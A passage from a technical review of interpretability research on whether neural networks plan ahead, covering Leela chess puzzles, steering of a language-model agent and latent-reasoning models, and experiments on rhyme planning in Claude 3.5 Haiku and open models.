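|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle a *forgotten puzzle* if the right first move ranks first after some intermediate layer but not in the output. They filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner's team had, and also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves more than 50% probability once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

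The right move ranking first after just one of the layers is weak evidence of a plan. It has many layers in which it could rank first, and the early layers favor captures, which is probably why the queen capture already leads after layer 0. The evidence for look-ahead has to come from the tests on the network's internal connections.

### What the network overlooks

A sacrifice occurs in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela replaces the right move with a quiet one. The filters favor sacrifices, which explains part of the 87.3%. In a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

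In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head also gives the player a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move Leela selects. This comparison uses positions in which the move has already been played, so it doesn't show that the network had the answer when it selected another move. In the original puzzle position, the value head's average win probability is only 21.6%, and it rises to 75.6% after the right move. The value head therefore reflects the win once the right move is on the board, but neither of Leela's outputs reflects it when Leela has to choose.

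### The look-ahead tests still come out positive

In forgotten puzzles, patching the target square of the third move reduced the log odds of the right first move much more than patching other squares did. The effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, which the researchers attribute to the right move's lower starting probability. A probe could identify the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles and 90% of solved ones.

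The researchers also ran a more demanding test of whether the right move ranked first because of look-ahead. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the right move still led after layer 13. In each, they cut the one connection in head L12H12 that carries information from the third move's square to the first's. The right move lost its lead in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with only 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 connections together. When they also cut the matching connection in a head in layer 13, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a similar control.

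These figures are lower bounds, because the information may also travel by other routes. Even so, a simpler rule might have been enough to put the right move first in more than half of the cases. There is good evidence that look-ahead produced many of the intermediate solutions, but not that it did so for all 8,648 puzzles.

Much of the reversal happens in the last layer's MLP. The right move leads in 43.7% of forgotten puzzles after layer 13, in 63.4% after the last layer's attention step, and in none after the MLP that follows. The zero is guaranteed because the researchers selected puzzles that the full network gets wrong, but if the loss had been gradual, fewer right moves would have remained for the last MLP to remove.

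### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favor safe moves. To measure this, they used scores from an older version of the chess program Stockfish for concepts such as king safety and threats. For a concept c, a layer's preference is

preference = Σ p(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where p(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m. If a layer gives 75% to a move that improves king safety by 8 points and 25% to one that worsens it by 20, its preference is 6 − 5, or +1. In the late layers, the preferences for protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats increased, while those for attacking declined.

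The researchers then calculated which direction in the activations would most increase the full network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They averaged this direction over 10,000 positions from computer games, so it contained no information about the puzzles. The edit was

h ← h + αNv

where v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and N is the average length of the activations in that layer. With α at −0.5 in layer 13, the edit pushed every square's vector away from this preference by half the average length. Leela then solved 71.7% of 8,595 forgotten puzzles that had played no part in choosing the layer or strength.

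In the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 that the original network had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved. When the researchers chose the edit's strength on half of these puzzles and tested it on the other half, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Fifty random directions, tested in the same way, did much worse on average. A forcing move is usually right in puzzles, so the gain doesn't imply that the edited network would play better in ordinary games.

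The edit might also work by promoting captures and checks, whatever their risk. The first move of the solution is a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, and concepts more closely tied to such moves tended to steer better. However, three of the four safety-related concepts, including the opponent's threats, steered better than expected from this trend. A general push toward forcing moves therefore explains some of the effect but probably not all of it.

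Two other results make it less clear that steering simply uncovers a hidden solution. With the same edit, Leela solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that it had not previously solved at any layer. In the forgotten puzzles, the right move already had a median probability of 15.9% before steering, so a moderate increase could have been enough to rank it first in many of them. But an edit in layer 2 supports the researchers' account more directly. It barely changed the right move's probability through the intermediate layers, and about three-quarters of the gain in log odds appeared in the final layer, so it seems to have worked mainly by weakening the late reversal.

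The late layers help in most positions. Among the solved puzzles, the reading after layer 13 gives the right move only 76.7% of the time. In the forgotten puzzles, training would also have rewarded the right move, because the tree search that supplies the policy head's training targets put an average of 93.1% of its visits on it. The researchers conclude that the network learned a preference for safety that is useful in ordinary games and applies it in rare positions where that preference is wrong. They don't know how the network implements this preference, and they tested its causes in only one network, though they found forgotten puzzles in four others. Stockfish's concepts are also only stand-ins for whatever the network represents.

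### What a failed redirection can mean

Suppose look-ahead adds 3 to the score of move A, a late preference for safety adds 4 to move B, and the moves otherwise score the same. If these are the only two moves, the network gives A a probability of about 27%. Disabling look-ahead lowers this to about 2%, a drop of 3 in log odds, but the network plays B with or without look-ahead. If an experimenter instead wrote in a plan that added 3 to the score of a third move, C, the network would still play B. Both edits change the log odds, but an experimenter who counted only the moves played would think they had failed.

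A failed redirection therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the plan is absent, since the network may hold the plan and act against it. But this explanation could be given for any failed edit, so it needs independent support. Two results in Leela provide that support. Cutting the look-ahead connections makes the right move less likely, and steering against the competing preference often restores that move.

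Researchers can also read some information in language models that they can't use to steer the models, including rhyme information that some models don't seem to use. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which examines medical errors, found no correlation between a probe's confidence and the effect of steering (r = −0.002). Two other studies from 2026 show that edits can fail for very different reasons.

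### An agent whose choice was hard to steer

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a small text maze with a key, a locked door and a goal. The model writes out its reasoning and then chooses one of four directions. The researchers used probes to estimate what the model represented about its situation, and they inferred how much it valued each situation from its choices. Their *belief-action gap* is

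gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action

with both values calculated from the decoded beliefs. The average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterward, even though the probes located the agent less accurately after reasoning. The value estimates are rough, however. They predicted only 29.2% of the model's choices before reasoning and 45.2% after it in situations left out of the fitting, when guessing among four directions would give 25%. Some of the gap may therefore reflect errors in the estimates.

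The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning, forced an answer, and found that its preferred direction typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. A decoder could predict how decisive the model was from activations at roughly the last 12 reasoning tokens before a forced answer. Its rank correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline based on the length of the reasoning.

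Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing a small part of the state with activations from another decision never produced the intended move, while replacing the whole state at the same tokens produced it in 20.8% of cases. Changing the text was far more effective, as a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct switched the answer in 62.5% of the cases where the model was most confident and in every case where it was least confident.

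Okcu and colleagues suggest that some of the agent's failures come from how it turns available information into action. They note that their failed edits don't show that the model doesn't use the information, since they tested only certain layers, directions and parts of the state. They also had no positive control, because they had no direction already known to steer this model. The edits tried to change which choice the model made, but the decoder read how settled the choice was. The written reasoning had a median length of 1,480 tokens, and the edits left most of it in place, so the model could still use it through attention. The weak Sokoban probe edits may have had a similar problem.

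### Steering thoughts that are not words

Some language models can do part of their reasoning without writing it down. In a method called COCONUT, the model feeds its final vector, called a *continuous thought*, back in as the next input instead of converting it into a word. *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (Huang and Qi, 2026) compares Llama models that use five continuous thoughts with versions that write their reasoning out. Huang and Qi tried to steer the sentiment, political stance or truthfulness of the answers, so the experiment concerns attitudes rather than plans.

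For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, steering succeeded in 46.0% of cases with written reasoning and 3.0% with continuous thoughts. Edit size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since in the political task the edits moved the activations by similar amounts in both versions of the model, about 12 and 13 standard deviations at the highest strength. Information about the attitude was also present. Given one example of each attitude, a probe would rank the two correctly 84% to 100% of the time, depending on the task.

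Huang and Qi propose a *latent-to-language transition gap*, in which the effect of an edit gets lost when the model starts writing. They converted the activations at each step into word probabilities and measured how much these changed from one step to the next. With continuous thoughts, the change at the start of writing was 15 to 24 times the typical change between thoughts, while with written reasoning the ratio was about 1.1 to 1.3. They suggest this may happen because training doesn't tie each continuous thought to a particular word. But they say that their experiments don't identify the cause in training, and that the models they compared have different weights. The jump coincides with the weak steering, but the experiment doesn't show that the jump blocks the edit.

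Alternatively, the model may make little use of its continuous thoughts. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped these thoughts between unrelated exam questions. A Llama 3 model's accuracy hardly changed (60.9% to 61.0%), whereas swapping written reasoning reduced it from 62.8% to 43.4%. The continuous thoughts had some influence, since swapping them changed 17.9% of the answers, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model does most of its reasoning elsewhere.

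This would differ from Leela's case, where removing look-ahead information lowers the odds of the right move. Swapping the continuous thoughts in Huang and Qi's own models would help distinguish the two explanations. If the answers barely changed, the thoughts had little influence on them to begin with, so there was little for the transition to block.

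## Did Claude 3.5 Haiku choose its rhyme before writing the line?

The last word of a rhyming line has to fit both the rhyme and the meaning. Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways Claude 3.5 Haiku could manage this while writing one token at a time. In *pure improvisation*, the model writes most of the line without regard to the rhyme and finds a suitable word at the end. In *planning*, it picks a likely last word before starting the line and then writes toward it. The researchers expected improvisation and set out to show that the model did not plan ahead, according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work.

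The main example is a prompt that asks for a rhyming couplet and supplies the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". When Claude 3.5 Haiku always takes the most probable next token, it adds "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model may have improvised, writing "like a starving" before finding an animal that rhymed, or it may have planned the line by choosing "rabbit" first, which would explain why it wrote a comparison.

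### Tracing "rabbit" back to the newline

The researchers started from the finished word and worked backward with an *attribution graph*, a map of the features that contributed to an output. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion methods paper, introduces the technique. The method replaces the model's MLPs with the more readable features of a cross-layer transcoder and adds an error term wherever this copy differs from the original. It also keeps the attention patterns fixed as they were in the original model's run. Each connection in the graph then measures how much one feature directly raises another feature or the score of the output word. The researchers dropped the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

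The graph for "rabbit" leads back to the newline at the end of the first line. Features on the word "it" activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et". These rhyme features activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline, before Claude has written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then strengthen "say rabbit" features at the last position before the rhyme. The features on the newline seem to be the ordinary ones for "rabbit" and "habit", which also respond when the model reads those words.

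An attribution graph describes the readable copy of the model, and it leaves out any influence that works by changing where the model attends. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treated the graph as a hypothesis and tested it by editing the original model's activations at the newline.

### Suppressing "rabbit"

In these experiments, suppressing a feature means more than switching it off. The usual edit was

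z ← −10z

where z is the feature's activation, so the edit pushed the model strongly away from the word. To inject a word, the researchers activated a feature for it at 5 or 15 times a maximum activation.

In the first tests, the researchers fixed the second line up to "His hunger was like a starving" and measured only how the model would finish it. Without an edit, "rabbit" had a probability of 81% and "habit" 19%. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features on the newline, six words earlier, "rabbit" fell to 2%, a drop of about 5.3 in log odds, and "habit" rose to 95%.

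"Habit" was the other candidate on the newline, though it makes little sense after "a starving". The edit distinguished between two particular words that rhyme, which is hard to explain if the newline stores only a rhyme sound.

By contrast, editing the rhyme features changed the sound of the most likely endings, but they were still animals. After the researchers suppressed the features for rhymes with "it", the most likely endings were "jaguar" (35%) and "cobra" (21%), which fit the meaning but not the rhyme. When they also injected features for rhymes with "ee", "chimpanzee" rose to 42%, followed by "flea" and "monkey".

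Suppressing the rhyme features also reduced the activity of the "rabbit" and "habit" features to less than a tenth of its usual level, as the graph predicted. This drop is weaker evidence than the changed endings, because the editing method fixes activations in the earlier layers and so guarantees some of the predicted internal changes. Lindsey and colleagues consider the effects on the model's output the most important check.

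### Rewriting the whole line

The researchers then let the model write the entire second line after each edit. They generated 500 lines per condition and recorded the last word of each.

| Edit on the newline | Most common last words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | "habit" 34%, "it" 34%, "rabbit" 22% | "His love for veggies was quite a habit" |
| Suppress "rabbit" | "it" 44%, "habit" 26%, "rabbit" 2% | "His hunger was a constant habit" |
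| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "it" 30%, "gift" and several others 1% each | "delicious bounty, victory's sweet gift" |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | "green" 73%, "sheen" 3%, "red" 2% | "freeing it from the garden's green" |
| Suppress rhymes with "it" | "blabber" 5%, "grabber" 4%, "bar" 3% | "A veggie feast for this hungry grabber" |
| Suppress rhymes with "it" and inject rhymes with "ee" | "glee" 14%, "see" 5% | "Then munched it chewing with glee" |

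Injecting "green" gave the clearest result. After the edit, 73% of the model's lines ended in "green", even though it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Without the edit, at most about 7% could have, because the other endings listed account for 93% of the lines.

A comparison with the earlier test suggests that the model also used the rest of the line to lead up to the injected word. When the researchers fixed the words "His hunger was like a starving" and injected "green" at three times the strength, the model's three most likely endings were "green", "gremlin green" and "rat's green", with a combined probability of 41%. The weaker injection succeeded more often when the model could choose the preceding words. The suppression strengths also differed between the two tests, so the comparison is only approximate.

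Suppressing "rabbit" made "habit" almost certain when the rest of the line was fixed. But when the model wrote the line itself, suppressing "rabbit" made "habit" less common, and more lines ended in "it". Without any edits, about a third of lines also ended in "it", and suppressing both planned words hardly changed that share. Those endings apparently did not depend on the planning features the researchers had found. The model might have planned them with other features or improvised them.

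Such strong edits also changed how the line began, in ways that have no obvious connection to the planned word. In the two conditions where the researchers suppressed both words, all 12 example lines begin with a lowercase letter, and nine begin with "de", as in "delighted" or "debating". None of the unedited examples begin either way.

### Why the words before the rhyme matter

A changed last word alone is evidence only of forward planning. Changed words earlier in the line are stronger evidence, because under the improvisation hypothesis the model writes them without regard to the ending. Also, an edit that only raised the score of "green" could not directly produce "freeing it from the garden's".

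Lindsey and colleagues built another attribution graph, starting from the word "like" instead of "rabbit". In this graph, the same "rabbit" features on the newline promoted features for comparisons that end in a noun, which raised the probability of "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features and let the model continue from "His hunger was", it wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit".

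The first changed word came immediately after "was", where neither "rabbit" nor "habit" was about to appear. The new words also suit the new ending, since a habit can be powerful but is unlikely to be compared with hunger. This fits both forward and backward planning, although the researchers call both forms basic. The model may have learned that rabbits often appear in comparisons. The "rabbit" features would then promote "like" by association, without the model working out how to reach its goal.

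The "green" lines raise a similar question. In the few that ended in "red", the injected word "green" appeared earlier in the line, as in "debating whether it was green or red". A change of topic could explain these lines, but it doesn't readily explain why 73% of all the edited lines ended in "green". The researchers did not measure how well the edited lines prepare for "green", as Maar's team later did for rhymes, and they report no comparison with random features on these poems.

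### Moving the edit along the prompt

The next experiment tested whether the edit had to be made at the newline. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token at a time, then measured the probability that the model would end the line with "green". Only the edit at the newline had an effect.

This is unsurprising for the suppression, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the newline. The injection is more informative because the researchers could add "green" anywhere, including just before the final word, where the shortest route to the output might have made it most effective. The injected feature came from another poem and normally responds to the word "green" in the text, including misspellings. Adding it at "starving" may therefore have only signaled that "green" had just appeared, which would not lead the model to write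 it next. At the newline, the same feature seems to represent a candidate for the end of the line.

If the edit had worked simply by raising the output score of "green", it should have worked at the last position too.

The sweep used only one poem. Jacopin also points out that the published result includes neither a baseline probability nor the size of the increase over it, and says that the original work gives no steering strength. The diagrams do give strengths for the edits to the last word and the whole line, but not for the sweep, so it is unclear whether the other positions would have stayed unresponsive to a stronger or weaker edit.

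### Twenty-five more poems

To test whether the result held beyond the carrot couplet, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". Injecting "green" changed this to "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and injecting "rabbit" changed it to "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

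The quality of these lines varies. A poem about a bot named Claude continued with "who tried to be helpful and green", where the last word seems tacked on to an otherwise ordinary line. Three of the four "rabbit" examples use "like a", which makes it easy to end almost any line with an animal. One of them ends in "hare" instead of "rabbit", which suggests that the feature represents the animal more than the exact word. Lindsey and colleagues don't explain whether a line ending in "hare" counted toward the 70%.

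They also don't state how strong these injections were or how many lines were generated. If they generated one line per injected word for each poem, as the examples suggest, 70% would be 35 of 50 lines, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%.

The 70% measures how often Claude followed a plan injected at the newline, not how often it plans on its own, because an injection supplies a word whether or not the model had already chosen one. Without an edit, the researchers found active features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their transcoder may lack features for some of the words, or that the model may not always plan. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

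### Translating the newline into words

Anthropic researchers returned to the carrot couplet in 2026 with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a method that needs no transcoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models to work as a pair. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a text explanation, and the second, the reconstructor, turns the explanation back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces the average of

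‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. An explanation therefore has to preserve information about the activation, although nothing in this measure requires it to be true. The explanations often invent details, so the researchers look for themes that recur.

At the newline after "grab it", the explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely end of the verse. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the text. They then passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to obtain a direction Δ. The edit, at the newline only, was

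h ← h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the size of the push relative to the length of the original activation. At α = 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common ones. One line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

Steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit is also weaker evidence of adaptation than the earlier change from "rabbit" to "habit", because a mouse fits into the same comparison as a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the edit could have promoted "mouse" in general, since the word appeared throughout the edited explanation. They report no position sweep for Opus 4.6, so it is unknown whether the edit works only at the newline in that model.

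They also tried replacing the activation at the newline with one reconstructed from the edited explanation, rather than adding a direction to the original activation. In Opus 4.6 this did not change the rhyme. They suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may not be translated accurately. But in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" at the layer where Lindsey's team had located the planning mechanism. This confirmed with a second tool that changing the activation at the newline can redirect the rhyme in the original model, at least in the original couplet.

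## Do the rhyme experiments hold up in open models?

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot edit Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations because the company has not released the model, so several have looked for rhyme planning in open models, whose weights anyone can download. Five papers from 2026 seem to reach very different conclusions. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal. Hanna and Ameisen find that models prepare a rhyme but do not write toward it, and Ma and Rui find an active planning site at the newline in only one of 14 models. Jacopin first reported replicating the Claude result in two small models, in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, and later corrected that report. Jacopin's second paper, *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no sign of a plan at the newline in small models.

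The papers differ in what they edited and where, as the table shows. Model sizes are given in parameters, so a 2B model has about 2 billion.

| Study | Models | Edit | Place | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues, January | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Add the average difference between two rhyme families | Last word of the first line, or newline | New rhymes; regeneration test | Last word works in all; newline works well in two Gemma sizes |
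| Hanna and Ameisen, April | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Suppress features for the old rhyme, strengthen those for a new one | End of the first line | New rhymes; whether the edited line favors them | About 40% redirected in larger models; the edited line does not favor the new rhyme |
| Jacopin, April | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Suppress and inject transcoder features | Each token in turn | Probability of the injected word | Works at the token just before the rhyme |
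| Ma and Rui, May | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Copy activations from a prompt with another rhyme | Last word, or newline | New rhymes | Newline works only in Gemma-3-27B (63% at layer 33) |
| Jacopin, September | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Inject features; copy the whole newline state (one model) | Each token in turn; newline | Probability of the injected word; rhymes in complete lines | Features work only next to the rhyme; copying the newline gives 11 new rhymes in 1,260 lines, against 4 without it |

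### Changing the end of the first line

Maar and colleagues chose ten families of rhyming words and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. To move a model from one family to another, they calculated

v = 1.5 × (average activation for the new family − average activation for the old family)

using 85 lines from each family. They added v at a single token and kept the layer and position that worked best. The model then wrote 50 second lines for each of the 20 remaining first lines. In one example, Gemma 2 9B had to rhyme with "wing" and wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it toward rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

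Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. Most produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. Only two models, which rhymed poorly to begin with, produced it much less often.

Ma and Rui reached a similar result by patching. Their paired prompts differed only in the last word of the first line, for example "fright" in one and "fear" in the other, so the patch changed the rhyme without changing the meaning much. In 12 of their 14 models, all but the two smallest Qwen3 models, patching that word at every layer produced the new rhyme in 37% to 90% of lines.

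Hanna and Ameisen made a narrower edit. They looked for features at the end of the first line that respond to a particular vowel or final consonant. They multiplied the activations of the original rhyme's features by −3 and raised those of a different rhyme to 7 times their usual values. About 40% of the second lines from the larger models then ended in the new rhyme. Even the 14B model rhymes only about 60% of the time without an edit, so this result is stronger than it may seem. The rule for finding rhyme features also missed many of them, which may have weakened the edit.

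All three methods can therefore change a rhyme from the end of the first line. But the last word of that line is also the rhyme cue, so an edit there can change the rhyme even in a model that improvises, using the cue only when it produces the rhyming word. The successful patches that Ma and Rui give as examples are mostly in the first few layers. One replaces "dark" with "night" at layer 0, where the activations contain little more than the identity of the word, so the edit is almost the same as typing "night" into the prompt.

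Hanna and Ameisen found a mechanism of this kind in the larger Qwen3 models. These models show little sign of planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark this stage become active and cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line. The heads bring the rhyme sound forward, where it influences the choice of the last word.

The researchers tested this account by strengthening the near-the-end features early in the line, which made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens too soon. Weakening the same features reduced rhyming to below 20% on couplets that the models had rhymed correctly, although the lines remained fluent. The researchers then left the features alone and diverted only five attention heads away from the end of the first line. Rhyming fell again, though by 20 to 30 percentage points less than when they weakened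 the features. The models therefore depend on attention to the first line, and an edit there can change what they retrieve.

### Do the earlier words lead up to the rhyme?

The results of Maar and colleagues and those of Hanna and Ameisen seem to conflict most directly on adaptation, meaning whether the words before the rhyme change to suit it.

Maar's team used the regeneration test from section 2, in which a model completes its own second line again without seeing the first. For example, after a first line ending in "brick", a model might write "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The team then gives the model only "And stood for years, enduring every" and measures how often it completes the line with a rhyme for "brick".

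All 23 models did better than chance on lines they had written without steering. For lines written under steering, the researchers counted completions that belonged to the new rhyme family. The rates were close to those for unsteered lines, so steering had changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in place and continued steering while the model supplied the last word of edited and unedited lines. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases. When they stopped steering, the model followed the cue in the first line and completed the edited lines with the *original* rhyme nearly 60% of the time, despite the words it had already written under the edit.

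However, the edit had changed those words. In the 8B and 14B models, edited lines departed from the original wording sooner than lines that differed only because of random sampling, but the changes did not make the new rhyme more likely.

Neither test is ideal. Hanna and Ameisen were still steering the model toward the new rhyme when they compared the two lines, and strong steering could hide a small advantage from the earlier words. The regeneration test avoids this problem, but a shared subject, such as the night sky, can produce the same result as preparation. Measuring chance from other rhyme families doesn't fully solve this, because each family has its own typical subjects. Steered lines are less vulnerable because their first lines come from a different rhyme family, but the averaged vector may still encode some of the subject.

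The regeneration test also does not show when the model chose its rhyme. "Bathed in a golden" prepares for "light", but Gemma may have chosen that ending only after writing "Soaring above". Maar and colleagues found some evidence of such late preparation in Gemma 2 9B. Two attention heads read the rhyme information throughout the second line but influenced the next word only at certain points, usually toward the end. At four of these points, the researchers set the two heads' activations to their values under steering and changed nothing else. This reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between two continuations.

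Hanna and Ameisen also found a few couplets in which features for a specific rhyme word became active shortly before the model wrote that word. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that these features reflect planning of short phrases rather than whole lines. If so, a model could start a line without representing its ending, select one midway, and still pass the regeneration test. The finding that all 23 models prepare for their rhymes is therefore compatible with planning only the last few words.

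### The handoff to the newline in Gemma-3-27B

A plan for the whole line would have to exist by the newline, so Ma and Rui first tested whether probes could predict the coming rhyme word there. In couplets, the rhyme word came eight tokens after the newline on average, and the probes predicted it far more accurately than they predicted a word eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, where they did no better than word frequencies alone. In the largest model of each family, the probes also did better at the newline than at the token after it. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model.

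Most of the models made little use of this information. When Ma and Rui patched the newline at every layer, 13 of the 14 models produced the new rhyme in at most 7% of lines, while Gemma-3-27B did so in 67%.

Ma and Rui then patched that model one layer at a time. In the early layers, changing the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme, while changing the newline did nothing. Around layer 30 of 62, the last word's effect dropped sharply and the newline's effect rose, reaching 63% at layer 33. They call this a handoff. By this depth, the later tokens seem to get the rhyme mainly from the newline.

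The 63% rate comes from only five pairs of prompts, whose individual rates ranged from 40% to 90%, and its 95% confidence interval is 48% to 78%. But on a larger set of prompts, steering at the newline with averaged differences also produced the new rhyme, in 85% to 95% of lines across layers 30 to 40.

To find out how the rhyme reaches the newline, Ma and Rui ranked the attention heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly the newline attended to the last word. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, and replacing the top three together had almost none. Replacing the top five together, all in layers 28 and 30, redirected 46% of lines. When fewer heads were replaced, the others may have still supplied the old rhyme.

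A stricter version of the test isolated the route through these heads:

1. Run the original prompt with only the last word's activations replaced, and save what the five heads write at the newline.
2. Run the original prompt again without that replacement, and insert the saved outputs at the newline.

Any new rhyme must then have traveled from the last word through the five heads to the newline. The intervention redirected 57% of lines, about 90% of the effect of replacing the entire newline state at the best layer. Intervening on random sets of heads or on MLP outputs at the newline had no effect. The 90% figure is imprecise because there were so few prompt pairs, but the heads clearly carry much of the information.

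Maar and colleagues had already found a strong newline effect in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test, but no comparable effect in Qwen3 or Llama models. The two papers therefore largely agree about the newline. They seem to conflict over whether planning is "universal" or only one model plans, mostly because the universal result comes from editing the last word.

What Gemma stores at the newline is less certain. The three strongest of the five heads give 95% to 99% of their attention to the last word, as expected if they only copy the rhyme cue to a new position. If so, the handoff would change where the model reads the cue from, but the model would not be choosing an ending in advance.

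Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that fits this explanation. It is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the newline after the first line of a couplet with that rhyme, but not on the newline after the second line, when there is nothing left to rhyme. Steering at the first newline with the difference between this feature's direction and one for rhymes with "deep" produced the "night" rhyme in 832 of 1,000 lines from one prompt. The feature therefore represents a sound the model can use rather than a specific word. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar feature is not active on the newline, and steering there has little effect.

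Maar's team also tried to steer between "night" and "light". The two words rhyme, so a stored sound could not favor either one. The edit at the newline changed a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. This suggests that the larger model's newline carries something more specific than a sound, although the edit was weaker than steering between rhyme families. The vectors came from only a few first lines, and lines that suggest "night" probably differ in subject from those that suggest "light". The result is therefore a weaker counterpart of the switch from "rabbit" to "habit" in Claude.

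When Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma-3-27B's attention to the newline, the model still rhymed and planned well by their measures. It also did so when they blocked only the last word, but blocking both made rhyming much worse. Each position seems to serve as a backup for the other, so editing the newline can be enough to redirect the rhyme even though the model doesn't strictly need that position. The regeneration scores were highest when the model could use both.

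Ma and Rui acknowledge that a successful patch may not show what the model does normally. The newline might influence the rhyme only when an experimenter inserts something there. But Gemma can rhyme without access to the last word, which suggests it can also use the newline's own contents.

The patched prompts that Ma and Rui list already include three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", which leaves the model less room to adapt the line to the new rhyme. The evidence for adaptation comes instead from Maar and colleagues. In the two Gemma models, their newline edits scored about as well on their planning measures as edits to the last word. This is the open-model result closest to the original Claude finding, because the edit works at the newline and the words after it fit the new rhyme.

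### Small models and the token before the rhyme

Jacopin's April paper uses *prolepsis* to mean that a network commits to an answer in an early layer, attention heads carry it forward, and no later layer corrects it. "Early" here refers to the layers that process a token, whereas the Claude experiment concerned an early position in the text. A model could therefore show prolepsis at the last token before a rhyme without having planned the rhyme at the start of the line.

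The main experiment used four-line poems that stop just before their final word. In one, the third line ends in "about". Jacopin suppressed features for that rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, injected a feature for "around", and repeated the edit at each token. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 for edits at every token except the final one, where it reached 0.457. Llama 3.2 1B showed a similar peak, with "that" reaching 0.777.

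These results show a single peak, as in Claude, but at a different position. Claude's peak was at the newline, before the model had written any of the line, while the small models' peak was right before the rhyme, where an edit can simply raise the score of the next word. Jacopin originally called this final token a "planning site", but in a revised version from July renamed it a "commitment site" and claimed to replicate only the finding that the edit works at one position. A note added to that version describes the newline as causally inert in these models. Jacopin also withdrew an analysis in which rhyme features had seemed active, because the program had read the activations from the wrong point in the network. When read correctly, the features' activity at the final token was exactly zero.

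Jacopin's September paper tests the newline more thoroughly, using four small models and six cross-layer transcoders in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. The edit worked best at the final token in six combinations and one token earlier in the seventh. In only two did it raise the injected word's probability enough to change the text. The features the edit was supposed to suppress were already inactive at the final token, so "suppressing" them there pushed the model away from a rhyme rather than removing an active plan.

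A prompt that ends just before the rhyme leaves the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin also cut the poems off after the third line and edited the model's representation at that newline. With "around" injected, Gemma 2 2B began 703 of 720 fourth lines with that word, but the injection hardly affected how the lines ended. One typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still rhymes with "about".

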